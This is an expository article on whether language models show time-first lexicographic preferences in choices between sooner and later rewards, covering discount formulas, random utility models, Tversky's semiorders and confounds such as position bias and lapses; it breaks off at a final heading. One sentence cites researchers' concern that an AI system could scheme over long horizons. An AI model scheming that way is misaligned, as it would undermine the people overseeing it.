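# Lexicographic choice in language models: ignoring the size of rewards when their dates differ

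## How choices between sooner and later rewards are measured

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions between outcomes that arrive at different times. In the standard experiment, people choose between a smaller reward at an earlier date and a larger one at a later date. Economists and psychologists have used it for decades to measure how patient people are. Since at least 2023, researchers have given the same choices to language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that generate text.

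One trial from the design of Goli and Singh's *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) offers a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month, the smaller-sooner option, and 2,000 tokens in thirteen months, the larger-later option. (Tokens here are a made-up currency, not the fragments of text that language models process.) A chooser who went by date alone would take the 1,000 tokens, even if the later offer rose to three million. Amounts would matter only when both offers fell on the same date. Economists call this ordering lexicographic, and Goli and Singh reported it in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

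A single trial cannot show whether a model ignores the size of rewards or is merely impatient, since either kind of chooser would take the sooner 1,000 tokens. The researcher has to vary the later amount, keep the dates fixed, and see whether the answers change.

### Why researchers ask language models

Goli and Singh wanted to know whether a model could stand in for the people who answer market surveys. They told the model to assume it was a survey participant, then offered it a choice between a sooner reward and a later one. They picked time preference partly because there are many human results to compare with. For this purpose, a model that answers unlike any known group of people is a poor substitute for a survey, even if its answers look sensible.

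Other researchers are interested in the model's own tendencies. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) searched the inner workings of a small model for the components that drive such choices. They are concerned with autonomous agents, which will have to weigh short-term gains against long-term effects, and they note that a short-sighted system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons. Human answers are only a reference point here, and it matters more whether the model's tendency is consistent across contexts.

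Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe models that already make purchases on people's behalf. One of the dilemmas they cite, whether to accept a longer wait for a lower price, is a small intertemporal choice. Goli and Singh mention mortgages, investments and insurance, where the sums are larger. An assistant that discounts next year's money far more steeply than its user does serves that user badly, even if another person might plausibly give the same answers.

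### Interest rates, discount rates and indifference points

Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019) call the standard trial "money earlier or later" in *Measuring Time Preferences*. More than 60% of the 222 empirical papers they collected used it. Four quantities describe each trial.

The delay is the time between the two reward dates. In the opening trial it is twelve months, not thirteen, because the chooser waits the first month for either reward.

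The implied interest rate is the yearly rate at which the smaller amount would grow into the larger one over the delay. With a sooner amount *r*₁, a delay of *d* months and an implied interest rate *i*, the later amount is

$$r_2 = r_1\,(1+i)^{d/12}.$$

A reward that doubles in twelve months has an implied annual interest rate of 100%. At that rate, a sooner offer of 1,000 tokens is paired with a later offer of 1,059 tokens when the delay is one month and 8,000 when it is thirty-six. Because lengthening the delay at a constant rate also changes the amount, anyone who wants to isolate the effect of amounts has to compare trials with the same delay.

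The discount rate, written δ, is the yearly rate at which a chooser marks down later rewards. Researchers can calculate the implied interest rate from the offer itself, but they can only infer the discount rate from choices. The two rates are equal at the indifference point, the later amount at which the chooser picks each option half the time. If that amount is 3,000 tokens in the opening trial, the chooser values 3,000 tokens a year later as much as 1,000 now, and both rates are 200%.

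Cohen and colleagues describe three common ways to find an indifference point. A price list shows a column of choices in which one amount changes step by step, and the researcher notes where the person switches. Random binary choice presents the pairs one at a time in shuffled order. In matching, the person fills in the amount that would make the two options equally good. In studies they review, matching gave lower required returns than price lists or binary choices. A gap between a model and a human benchmark may therefore be partly due to the format of the question.

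The yearly figure can also mislead when delays are short. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a price list that compares 20 cents in four weeks with a shrinking sum in one week. In one answer, the switch to the 20 cents comes when the sooner sum drops from 17 cents to 16. That sounds like mild impatience over three weeks, but compounded over a year, the discount rate is between about 1,600% and 4,700%.

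Another reason Goli and Singh placed the sooner date a month away is that an offer of money today would mix ordinary discounting with present bias, the extra weight people may give to a reward they can have at once. This bias seems to be small for money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and estimated that people multiply the value of any delayed sum by about 0.94, on top of the usual discount. The factor was 0.75 for rewards other than money.

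### Two discount formulas

A discount function converts a later reward into its value today. The exponential version takes off the same proportion every year. An amount *A* that arrives after *D* years has the value

$$V = \frac{A}{(1+\delta)^{D}}.$$

At a discount rate of 200%, 2,000 tokens two years away are worth 2,000/3², or about 222 tokens now.

The hyperbolic version takes off proportionally less as the wait grows:

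$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}.$$

Here *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. With *k* = 2 per year, the same 2,000 tokens are worth 2,000/5, or 400, after two years. Both formulas give 667 tokens after one year, but in the second year the exponential chooser divides by three again, while the hyperbolic chooser divides by only 1.67.

Researchers have not quite settled which of the two formulas describes people better. *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards* reports that the hyperbolic formula fits most data best, and Cohen and colleagues report many experiments in which the yearly return that people demand falls as the delay gets longer. But Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021) pooled 56 studies in *Individual Discount Rates* and found little systematic relation between the length of the delay and the estimated rate. The dispute hardly matters for detecting a chooser who ignores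 amounts, because both formulas have *A* in the numerator, so increasing the later reward always increases its value.

Both also treat 2,000 tokens as exactly twice as good as 1,000. If the second thousand adds less satisfaction than the first, some of the apparent impatience comes from this diminishing return, and the true discount rate is lower than the estimate. Cohen and colleagues raise the deeper objection that people can borrow and save. Someone who can borrow at 10% a year should accept any safe later payment that offers a higher return, and take out a loan if they need the money sooner. Human answers therefore reflect credit conditions as well as patience. A language model has no expenses or bank account, and its discount rate is best read as a summary of its answers.

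### Why answers become probabilities

A language model asked the same question a hundred times may choose the sooner reward in seventy answers and the later one in thirty. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the most likely piece is almost always drawn, and higher values give the others more of a chance. Goli and Singh left the temperature at its default of 1 and cleared the conversation before each question so that no answer could influence the next. They measured the share of answers that chose the later reward in each condition. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the same share for newer models, over a grid of amounts and delays.

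Economists already had a tool for choices that vary in this way, since people are inconsistent too. Random utility theory, as Reusens and colleagues summarise it, splits the value of an option into a systematic part and an error. The version that Goli and Singh adopted makes the chance of picking an option depend on its discounted value relative to the other's. With *V*ₛ for the value of the sooner option and *V*ₗ for that of the later one,

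$$P(\text{later}) = \frac{V_L^{1/\mu}}{V_S^{1/\mu}+V_L^{1/\mu}}.$$

The parameter μ describes how noisy the choices are. When μ is close to zero, the chooser takes the more valuable option almost every time. When μ is very large, the chooser takes each option about half the time, whatever the options are worth.

The rule is easier to read as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing later divided by the chance of choosing sooner. Dividing one probability by the other leaves

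$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{V_L}{V_S}.$$

Under exponential discounting, the first month marks down both options equally and cancels. The later amount exceeds the sooner one by a factor of (1+*i*)^(*d*/12), and the delay marks it down by (1+δ)^(*d*/12). Hence

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \frac{d}{12\mu}\,\ln\frac{1+i}{1+\delta}.$$

In the opening trial, *d* = 12 and *i* = 1 (100%). For a chooser with δ = 2 and μ = 1, the fraction in front equals one, and the logarithm of 2/3 is about −0.41. The odds of taking the 2,000 tokens are two to three, so this chooser takes them 40% of the time.

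The right-hand side always rises with *i*. For the same chooser and the same twelve-month delay, the share of later choices is 26% at an implied interest rate of 5%, 33% at 50%, 40% at 100% and 50% at 200%, which equals the chooser's discount rate. A higher discount rate lowers these shares and more noise makes them rise less, but they still rise. With μ = 10, the share goes from 47% to 50% over the same range. If a chooser went by date alone, the share would not change with the interest rate.

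To estimate δ and μ, Goli and Singh searched for the pair of values that made the observed answers most probable. This requires trials at several interest rates, because different pairs can fit a single trial equally well. For example, a share of 40% in the opening trial fits both δ = 2 with μ = 1 and δ = 5 with μ = 2.7.

For a language model, the estimate of μ also depends on temperature, which the researcher sets. When the model answers with a single token, "1" or "2", temperature divides the log-odds just as μ does. Halving the temperature would turn the 40% above into 31% but would not change the indifference point. For any one wording of the question, δ is therefore safer than μ to compare across studies.

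### What people do

Goli and Singh cite experiments in which more people choose the later payment when it carries a higher interest rate, and ordinary survey methods rely on this. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, questioned 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans in the sample chose between 500 dollars now and 550 in a year. Those who took the 500 were then offered 600 dollars in a year and, if they still declined, 750. The procedure makes sense only if most people would wait for a large enough payment.

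Estimates of the typical human discount rate vary widely. Matousek and colleagues collected 927 estimates, with a mean of 80% a year and a median of 37%. They suspect that researchers tend to discard zero and negative results as implausible while keeping equally doubtful large ones. After correcting for this, they put the mean at 33%, which they chose from a range of 15% to 63% across different correction methods. All these rates are below the 100% offered in the opening trial, so a person with any of them would value the later 2,000 tokens more than the sooner 1,000. At 33%, the 2,000 tokens are worth about 1,500 at the sooner date.

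Language models do not receive the tokens they choose, so their rewards are hypothetical. Their choices may still be comparable with those of humans, because Matousek and colleagues found no systematic difference between real and hypothetical rewards in human experiments. More than half of the estimates in their collection come from experiments with hypothetical rewards.

People also tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, which is called the magnitude effect. In an experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, summarised in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, participants named the amount in a year that they would value as much as a given sum now. They discounted 60 dollars by 39%, 350 dollars by 34% and 4,000 dollars by 29%. According to *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs*, the pattern also holds for health, candy and vacations.

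Not every individual shows the magnitude effect. Ruggeri and colleagues looked for people who reversed their choice when both amounts grew tenfold, such as by taking 500 dollars now over 550 in a year but 5,500 dollars in a year over 5,000 now. Only 13.8% of participants did so. This is a demanding test, because someone whose discount rate drops from 40% to 30% turns down a 10% return both times and is not counted.

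The log-odds formula cannot account for the magnitude effect because it uses only the ratio of the two rewards, so multiplying both amounts by ten does not change the result. When people depart from the formula, they respond to the size of the sums as well as to the rate of return.

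## What a lexicographic preference is

A dictionary lists "azure" before "baby" because *a* comes before *b*. Later letters matter only when the first letters are the same. A chooser with lexicographic preferences compares two options in the same way, going through their attributes in a fixed order and choosing based on the first one that differs.

For a dated reward, the attributes are the time *t* until it arrives and its amount *r*, which is always positive here. Under the time-first ordering, the chooser prefers an offer (*t*, *r*) to another offer (*t*′, *r*′) if

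$$t < t' \quad\text{or}\quad (t = t' \ \text{and}\ r > r').$$

The result depends heavily on which attribute comes first. The table ranks the same four offers both ways.

| Offer | Rank with date first | Rank with amount first |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 tokens in one month | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 tokens in one month | 2 | 4 |
| 1,200 tokens in three months | 3 | 3 |
| 27,000 tokens in thirty-seven months | 4 | 1 |

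A chooser that compares dates first uses the amount only to order the two offers due in one month. Comparing amounts first moves the 27,000-token offer from last place to first, and the date then only orders the two offers of 1,200 tokens. An amount-first chooser would wait three years for one extra token, so a lexicographic preference does not necessarily imply impatience.

### An ordering without a rate of exchange

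Psychologists call a rule like this non-compensatory, because no advantage on a less important attribute can make up for a disadvantage on a more important one. In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, the economists Manzini and Mariotti (2012) doubt that many people are so rigid. They argue that even among house buyers who put price first, very few would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

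A discount rate is a rate of exchange between time and money, which researchers measure by finding the point where a chooser is indifferent between two offers. A time-first chooser has no discount rate, not even a very high one, because it is never indifferent between two different offers. It takes the earlier offer if the dates differ and the larger one if the dates match.

The time-first ordering ranks any two offers, contains no cycles, and favours more over less and sooner over later. Adding a year to both dates never changes the ranking. Exponential discounting has all these properties too. The time-first ordering lacks only continuity, the requirement that a strict preference survive small enough changes to the offers. Given a choice of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens in one month, a time-first chooser takes the 2,000. If the 2,000 tokens arrive even a second later, the same chooser takes the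 1,000. An exponential chooser with a discount rate of 200% still takes the 2,000 after an extra day's delay, which lowers their value only to about 1,994.

Because of this break, no utility function can represent the ordering if dates and amounts can vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954. A utility function gives every offer a real number, with higher numbers for better offers. Suppose one existed for the time-first ordering. At each date, 2,000 tokens would score higher than 1,000, so the two scores would mark the ends of an interval on the number line. Intervals for different dates could not overlap, since both offers at the earlier date rank above both offers at the later one. Every interval contains at least one fraction, so every date would have a fraction of its own. But a numbered list can include every fraction and cannot include every point in a continuous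 stretch of time, so there are more dates than fractions and the function cannot exist.

### Steep discounting can give the same answers

Debreu's argument needs a continuum of dates, and no experiment offers one. As Tversky noted in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), a transitive ranking of a finite or countable set always has a utility function. If rewards arrive only on whole days, one that works for the time-first ordering is

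$$U(t,r) = -t + \frac{r}{1+r},$$

with *t* in days. Each day of waiting costs a full point, while the part that depends on the amount is always less than one. This function rises with every extra token, yet no number of tokens can make up for one day.

Even ordinary exponential discounting can produce the same ordering on a finite list of offers. Suppose a chooser discounts at 201% a year and values the four offers in the table as of month one. The 1,200 and 1,000 tokens due that month keep their full value, the 1,200 due two months later are worth about 999, and the 27,000 due three years later are worth about 990. This chooser ranks the offers in exactly the time-first order, even though it weighs every amount against every wait.

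The same construction works for any finite list with more than one date. Let *R* be the largest amount on the list divided by the smallest, and let *g* be the shortest gap, in years, between two different dates. For a pair with different dates, the sooner amount is at least 1/*R* times the later one. Discounting divides the later amount by at least (1+δ)^*g* relative to the sooner one. The sooner offer therefore wins every such pair if

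$$(1+\delta)^{g} > R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta > R^{1/g}-1.$$

When the dates match, discounting reduces both amounts by the same proportion, so the larger one is preferred, as the ordering requires. For the four offers, *R* is 27 and *g* is one sixth of a year, so the formula gives a δ of about 387 million. This is far more than the 201% that was enough, because the formula also covers a pair that is not on the list, in which the reward grows 27-fold in two months.

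The two rankings no longer match if the last offer rises to 28,000 tokens. The chooser with the 201% rate then values it at about 1,027 and moves it from fourth place to second, while a time-first chooser leaves it in fourth. A slightly higher discount rate would restore the match, but a large enough increase in the offer would break it again.

In Goli and Singh's trials, the later reward never implies an interest rate above 200%. A chooser that discounts at any higher rate, without noise, would always take the sooner reward, and would take the larger of two rewards due on the same date. A time-first chooser would do the same. A set of choices that fits the strict ordering perfectly therefore also fits some discount rate, and can establish only a lower limit on that rate.

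### When small differences do not count

Someone who cares more about dates than amounts might still treat two dates a few days apart as equal. Tversky described a rule of this kind, the lexicographic semiorder. The chooser goes by the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than a fixed threshold, and otherwise goes by the next attribute. Tversky's example is an employer who wants the brighter of two applicants but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. If the scores are less than three points apart, the employer hires the more experienced applicant.

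This sensible allowance can make choices go round in a circle. Suppose that a chooser puts dates first but ignores differences of one month or less, and consider three offers:

- A: 1,000 tokens in one month
- B: 1,100 tokens in two months
- C: 1,200 tokens in three months

The dates of A and B are close enough to ignore, so the chooser takes B for its larger amount. For the same reason, the chooser takes C over B. But A and C are two months apart, so the chooser goes by date and takes A over C, which means each offer loses to one of the others.

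The strict ordering cannot produce such a cycle. If one offer beats a second and the second beats a third, the first cannot be due later than the third. If the first is due earlier, it beats the third. If they are due on the same date, the second must be too, and the first beats the third because its amount is larger.

Tversky looked for real cycles in people's choices between gambles. The five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of winning 5 dollars to an 11 in 24 chance of winning 4 dollars. Each step raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart by probability. Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of the pattern in an earlier session, and they chose between every pair twenty times over five weeks.

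One of the eight students preferred the gamble with the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of the choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the 5-dollar gamble only 15% of the time when the choice was between the two ends of the series. Six of the eight showed cycles of this kind, and five departed from transitivity by a statistically significant amount. In an interview afterwards, another participant described the rule quite accurately as choosing the bigger prize when the chances are close and the better chance when they are far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own choices had obeyed it.

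Researchers still dispute how common such cycles are. A person whose ranking changes between occasions can appear to choose in a circle without ever having a circular preference. For example, someone who uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, with the best option written first, picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reconsidered data from Tversky and more than twenty other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. Birnbaum (2010) ran four studies of a variant of the semiorder and found that very few people showed the cycles it predicts, while most people combined the attributes. More recently, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, again compared compensatory and non-compensatory explanations.

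### Rules of this kind in human choice over time

The economist Ariel Rubinstein thinks that people often simplify choices between dated rewards by asking which attributes look alike. In the procedure he proposes in *"Economics and Psychology"?* (2003), the chooser first checks whether one offer is both larger and sooner. If neither is, the chooser asks whether the amounts or the dates are similar. If only one attribute looks similar, the chooser decides by the other. If both or neither do, the chooser uses a further criterion, which Rubinstein doesn't specify.

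Rubinstein tested the idea on 456 students. One group chose between 467 dollars in June 2004 and 607.07 dollars a year later, and 55% were willing to wait. The other group chose between 467 dollars on June 16, 2005 and 467.39 dollars the next day, and 54% refused to wait. But 39 cents a day adds up to about 142 dollars over a year, more than the 140.07 dollars for which most of the first group would wait. A person who discounts exponentially or hyperbolically would not give both majority answers. Similarity could explain them, because students who see 467 and 467.39 dollars as the same amount would choose by date. The evidence is modest, since the majorities were narrow and came from different students. Rubinstein puts the probability of such a result from random answers at about 3%.

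Stevens (2016), in *Intertemporal Similarity*, contrasts discounting, in which the chooser combines amount and delay into a single value, with models like Rubinstein's, in which the chooser compares each attribute separately. But comparing attributes separately does not mean putting time first. In Rubinstein's procedure, the date decides the choice only when the amounts look similar, and three million tokens would not look similar to 1,000.

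Manzini and Mariotti's *A Vague Theory of Choice over Time* (2005) uses the time-first ordering as a fallback. In their model, the chooser takes the offer with the higher discounted value if the two values differ by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the chooser takes the earlier offer, or the larger one if the dates match. (Another version of the model compares amounts before dates.) One of their examples has rewards of 8, 9 and 10 after one, two and three periods. At a discount rate of 5% per period, these are worth about 7.6, 8.2 and 8.6. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10 beats the 8 on discounted value. The values in the other two pairs differ by less than the threshold, so the earlier reward wins, and the 8 beats the 9 while the 9 beats the 10, which makes the preferences cyclic.

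If the threshold is larger than any difference in discounted value on the list, the fallback decides every choice and the model becomes the strict time-first ordering. For people, Manzini and Mariotti have a reason to prefer the version that compares amounts first. Moving both offers further into the future shrinks the difference between their discounted values, so the fallback decides more often. If it compared dates first, people would become less willing to wait for the larger reward when both offers are distant, but in experiments they usually become more willing.

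### Choosers whose answers vary

All these rules determine the choice for most pairs, but some allow a random choice when they don't. In the simulations in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (Cao, Nock and Davis, 2026), a semiorder chooser picks at random when no attribute differs by more than the threshold. A language model's answers can vary even on pairs that the strict ordering settles. GPT-3.5 sometimes picked the smaller of two rewards due on the same date, so Goli and Singh needed a definition of lexicographic choice that allows for error.

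They start with the kind of chooser that discounting models describe. Let *U*(*t*, *r*) be the value of an offer on a particular occasion, including a random error. Goli and Singh call such a random utility function "proper" if, for any two dates and any first amount *r*₁, the probability

$$v(r_2) = P\big(U(t_2,r_2) > U(t_1,r_1)\big)$$

is an increasing function of *r*₂. In an ordinary trial, this means that a larger later reward attracts more choices. Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both meet the condition once there is some noise, as in the log-odds formula of the previous section.

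Here "increasing" has to mean strictly increasing. Otherwise a chooser who never took the later reward would count as proper, since their probability of choosing it would be zero at every amount and so never fall. But the strict reading also excludes discounting without noise, where the probability jumps from zero to one at the indifference point and is flat on either side. The definition therefore separates noisy discounting from a complete disregard of amounts, and a noise-free discounter fits neither description.

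Goli and Singh call a random utility function lexicographic if it meets two conditions. When the dates differ, the choice is statistically independent of both amounts. When the dates match, it is not. For different dates the first condition comes to

$$P\big(\text{choose }(t_1,r_1)\text{ over }(t_2,r_2)\big) = g(t_1,t_2),$$

where *g* can be any function of the two dates. A model might take the sooner reward 95% of the time when the delay is one month and 60% of the time when it is three years, provided that these shares stay the same at every pair of amounts.

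A semiorder chooser who ignores date differences of up to a month doesn't meet this definition, because they choose by amount when offers are a few weeks apart. An experiment can show this only if some of its delays are short enough for the chooser to ignore. The shortest delay in Goli and Singh's trials is one month, so a chooser with a two-week threshold would look strictly lexicographic in all of them.

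The definition also includes models that nobody would describe as putting time first. A model that flips a fair coin when the dates differ and picks the larger reward when they match has no preference about time. It still satisfies both conditions, with *g* equal to one half, because its choice depends on the amounts only when the dates are equal. A model that always waits for the later reward also qualifies, with *g* equal to zero for the sooner offer. The condition for equal dates would even allow a model that reliably picks the smaller of two same-date rewards, because its choices depend on the amounts.

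To rule out these cases, the definition needs a direction. Tversky counted an option as preferred when a person chose it more than half the time, and the same standard works here. A chooser is time-first lexicographic in the stronger sense if, for all amounts,

$$P\big(\text{choose }(t_1,r_1)\text{ over }(t_2,r_2)\big) = g(t_1,t_2) > \tfrac12 \quad\text{whenever } t_1<t_2,$$

and

$$P\big(\text{choose }(t,r_1)\text{ over }(t,r_2)\big) > \tfrac12 \quad\text{whenever } r_1>r_2.$$

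The coin-flipper now fails because the condition requires probabilities above one half. The model that always waits and the model that prefers smaller rewards fail too. For any chooser that passes, the majority answer to each pair follows the strict ordering, so these answers cannot form a cycle. A model that took the sooner reward only 51% of the time at every pair of amounts would still meet the condition, although its answers would be hard to tell from coin flips without thousands of trials. The closer both probabilities are to one, the more closely the chooser follows the strict ordering.

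## How it differs from impatience, weak sensitivity and noise

A model that takes the sooner reward in nine trials out of ten may be choosing by date alone. Alternatively, it may discount the future very steeply, respond only weakly to amounts, reject any delay beyond some limit, favour the option listed first, answer partly at random, or treat large or distant rewards as less likely to be paid. Researchers can separate most of these explanations by raising the later amount while the dates stay fixed, lengthening the delay while the amounts stay fixed, and putting both rewards on the same date.

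Transport researchers have met the same problem in surveys that ask people to choose between trips differing in time, fare and comfort, where some people always pick the fastest or the cheapest. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, studied such people in three Norwegian surveys, where times and fares normally varied by only 25% either side of the person's usual trip. Before making their choices, a large majority of them had said that the range of their favoured attribute was "very important" to them. People with higher incomes and longer journeys were more likely to choose by travel time alone, as one would expect if they valued time highly. The researchers could not rule out mental shortcuts, but they attributed most of the pattern to strong preferences and too narrow a range of offers.

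### A very high discount rate

Rios-Sialer and colleagues write the value of a dated reward as its amount *r* multiplied by a weight λ that depends on when it arrives. Exponential and hyperbolic discounting are both special cases. As long as the weight stays above zero, the later offer is the more valuable one whenever

$$r_2 > r_1\,\frac{\lambda(t_1)}{\lambda(t_2)}.$$

Steep discounting only raises the amount at which a chooser switches to the later reward. Below that amount, a steep discounter gives the same answers as a time-first chooser, apart from noise.

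People who seem never to trade one attribute for another usually do so when the offer improves. Cairns and van der Pol (2004), in *Repeated follow-up as a method for reducing non-trading behaviour*, asked 203 university students to choose between future states of health that differed in timing and duration. They adjusted each follow-up question to the previous answer, and only one student never traded one for the other. The same procedure would show whether a language model behaves like these students.

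### A response that is weak or levels off

A noisy chooser may respond to amounts so faintly that an experiment misses it. The log-odds formula for exponential discounting, rewritten in terms of amounts, offers a check:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \frac{1}{\mu}\left[\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1}-\frac{d}{12}\ln(1+\delta)\right].$$

The delay *d* lowers the log-odds by a fixed quantity, whatever the amounts. The response to amounts depends only on the noise parameter μ, so it should be just as strong when the dates differ as when they match.

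Suppose a model picks 2,000 tokens over 1,000 in 80% of trials when both are due on the same date. Those are odds of four to one, so doubling an amount multiplies the odds of choosing it by four. If the model takes the later reward in 10% of trials at some longer delay, doubling that reward should raise the share to 31%. If the model chooses by date first, the share would stay at 10%. This check assumes equal noise in both kinds of trial, but comparing offers with different dates may well be noisier.

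A response can also be strong at first and then level off. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, suspect that raising an interest rate from 1% to 2% has more effect on people than raising it from 20% to 21%. A more extreme case appears in one part of a model by Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, which divides the difference between two amounts by their average:

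$$\frac{r_2-r_1}{(r_1+r_2)/2}.$$

This ratio is always below 2. If the sooner offer is 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.67 for a later offer of 2,000 tokens, 1.86 for 27,000 and 1.999 for three million. A chooser who judged amounts only by this ratio would notice the increase from 1,000 to 2,000 but barely notice the increase from 27,000 to three million. If the delay counted for more than 2 on the same scale, the chooser would take the sooner offer however large the later one was.

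The full model also includes the absolute difference in money, which has no upper limit. Ericson and colleagues gave 1,000 people 25 hypothetical choices each, and their model predicted held-out choices better than exponential or hyperbolic discounting did. Levelling off is therefore a realistic possibility, and researchers who used only enormous later amounts could mistake it for ignoring size completely, so some of the later amounts should be only slightly larger than the sooner one.

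### A cut-off on delay

Some choosers might weigh amount against delay when the delay is six months or less, and reject anything longer. Raising the later reward would then make them choose it more often at three months but have no effect at twelve. As the delay grew, the share of choices for the later reward would drop suddenly past six months. The lexicographic semiorder is similar, except that its chooser considers only the amounts when the dates are close enough.

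Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, point out that people with a threshold look lexicographic if none of the survey's questions reach it. An experiment whose delays all exceed six months would have this problem.

The limit might instead apply to the date itself. Someone who disregards everything after two years has no clear basis for choosing between two rewards due in month thirty, while someone with a limit on the delay between rewards would take the larger. Adding the same number of months to both dates would show which limit applies.

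### Position bias

If the sooner reward is always listed first, a preference for the first option looks exactly like a preference for the earlier date. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that all but one of the open-weight models tested favoured the first option to some degree.

*DIAL* (2026) studies models that judge pairs of texts and treats position bias as a constant added to the difference between the two scores. In a choice between dated rewards, this bias would raise the log-odds of choosing the later reward when it is listed first and lower them when it is listed second. Researchers can estimate the constant by showing each pair in both orders.

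Averaging over both orders prevents a pure position bias from producing a majority for the sooner reward, but the bias can still hide a response to amounts. Suppose that, without any bias, a chooser would take the later reward 40% of the time, and 50% after its amount is increased. If the bias adds 3 to the log-odds of choosing whichever reward is listed first, the 40% becomes 93% when the later reward is listed first and 3% when it is listed second, or 48% on average. Increasing the amount then raises the average from 48% to 50%, a change of two points instead of ten.

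Labels are a separate source of bias. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that models react more to an option's label than to its position, and describes a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when researchers shuffled the options. If the sooner reward is always labeled "A", shuffling the order does not remove this bias, so the label has to change along with the position.

Position bias can show that amounts matter to a model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this bias is strongest in model judges when the two answers are of similar quality. For a time-first chooser, changing the amounts never makes two differently dated offers more evenly matched, so its position bias should not depend on them. If swapping the order of the offers changes a model's answers much more often at some amounts than at others, the amounts are probably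 influencing its choices.

### Random answering

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, distinguish imprecise choices, which still favour the better option, from lapses, which ignore the options altogether. If a model lapses in a share ε of trials and otherwise takes the later reward with probability *p*, the overall share of later choices is

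$$P(\text{later}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With a lapse rate of 40%, this share always lies between 20% and 80%. Imprecision alone doesn't cap the share, so a large enough amount can still bring it close to 100%. In same-date trials, as the gap between the amounts grows, the share for the larger reward levels off at 80% if the model lapses at this rate, but keeps rising if the model is only imprecise. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 scenarios ten times to help estimate how precise each model was and how often it lapsed.

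Lapses pull every choice share towards one half, so they can make a strong preference for the sooner reward look weaker but cannot create one. If the same model took the later reward in 20% of trials, all of those choices could be lapses.

In a short questionnaire, noisy choices can also look as if they follow a strict rule. Rouwendal and Blaeij, in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, show that the standard logit model, which weighs all attributes and adds random error, is compatible with answers that look lexicographic. A chooser with a 90% chance of taking the sooner reward in each of nine trials has a 39% chance of taking it in all nine.

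### Suspicion of large or distant promises

A chooser may value a later reward less because it might never arrive. If the promise has the same chance *h* of failing each year, a reward of *A* after *D* years has an expected value of *A*(1−*h*)^*D*. This is equivalent to exponential discounting, so doubt about delivery predicts the same choices as impatience. For example, a yearly failure rate of two thirds corresponds to a discount rate of 200%.

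Doubt about whether large rewards will be paid can make a chooser ignore the size of a later reward. Suppose a chooser believes that a promise of 1,000 tokens is certain to be kept, one of 2,000 has an even chance and one of 27,000 has a 1 in 27 chance. Each is then worth 1,000 tokens on average, so raising the later amount makes it no more attractive. But the same doubts would also give this chooser no reason to prefer the larger of two rewards due on the same date. The same-date control therefore has to include the largest amounts used in the main experiment.

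Expectations about large rewards may matter most when the delay is short. In two experiments with 670 people, Skylark, Chan and colleagues (*The delay-reward heuristic*, 2020) hid either the later amount or the delay. Participants guessed that longer delays came with larger rewards, and larger rewards with longer delays. A huge reward after a short delay breaks this pattern and might look too good to be true.

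Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to reason before choosing and sorted the words it used into topics. Talk of risk and uncertainty became more common as the delay grew but not as the interest rate rose, which fits doubts about the delay better than doubts about the size of the reward. However, the reasons a model gives may not be what drives its choices.

### The predictions side by side

The entries for position bias and random answering describe models that do nothing else, with the order of the options balanced.

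| Explanation | Later amount rises, dates fixed | Delay rises, amounts fixed | Dates equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-first choice | No change | Share may vary, but the sooner reward keeps its majority | Mostly the larger reward |
| Very high discount rate | More later choices once the amount nears the tipping point | Fewer later choices | Mostly the larger reward |
| Weak response to amounts | Slow rise in later choices | Fewer later choices | Larger reward only slightly favoured |
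| Response that levels off | Rise at modest amounts, then almost none | Fewer later choices | Larger reward favoured, with little gain from further increases |
| Cut-off on delay | Rise below the cut-off, no change above it | Sudden drop at the cut-off | Mostly the larger reward |
| Position bias | No change, each option half the time | No change | Each option half the time |
| Random answering | No change, each option half the time | No change | Each option half the time |
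| Suspicion of large promises | Little rise, or a fall | No change from this cause | Larger reward loses some or all of its appeal |
| Suspicion of distant promises | More later choices | Fewer later choices | Mostly the larger reward |

### Why interest rates are not amounts

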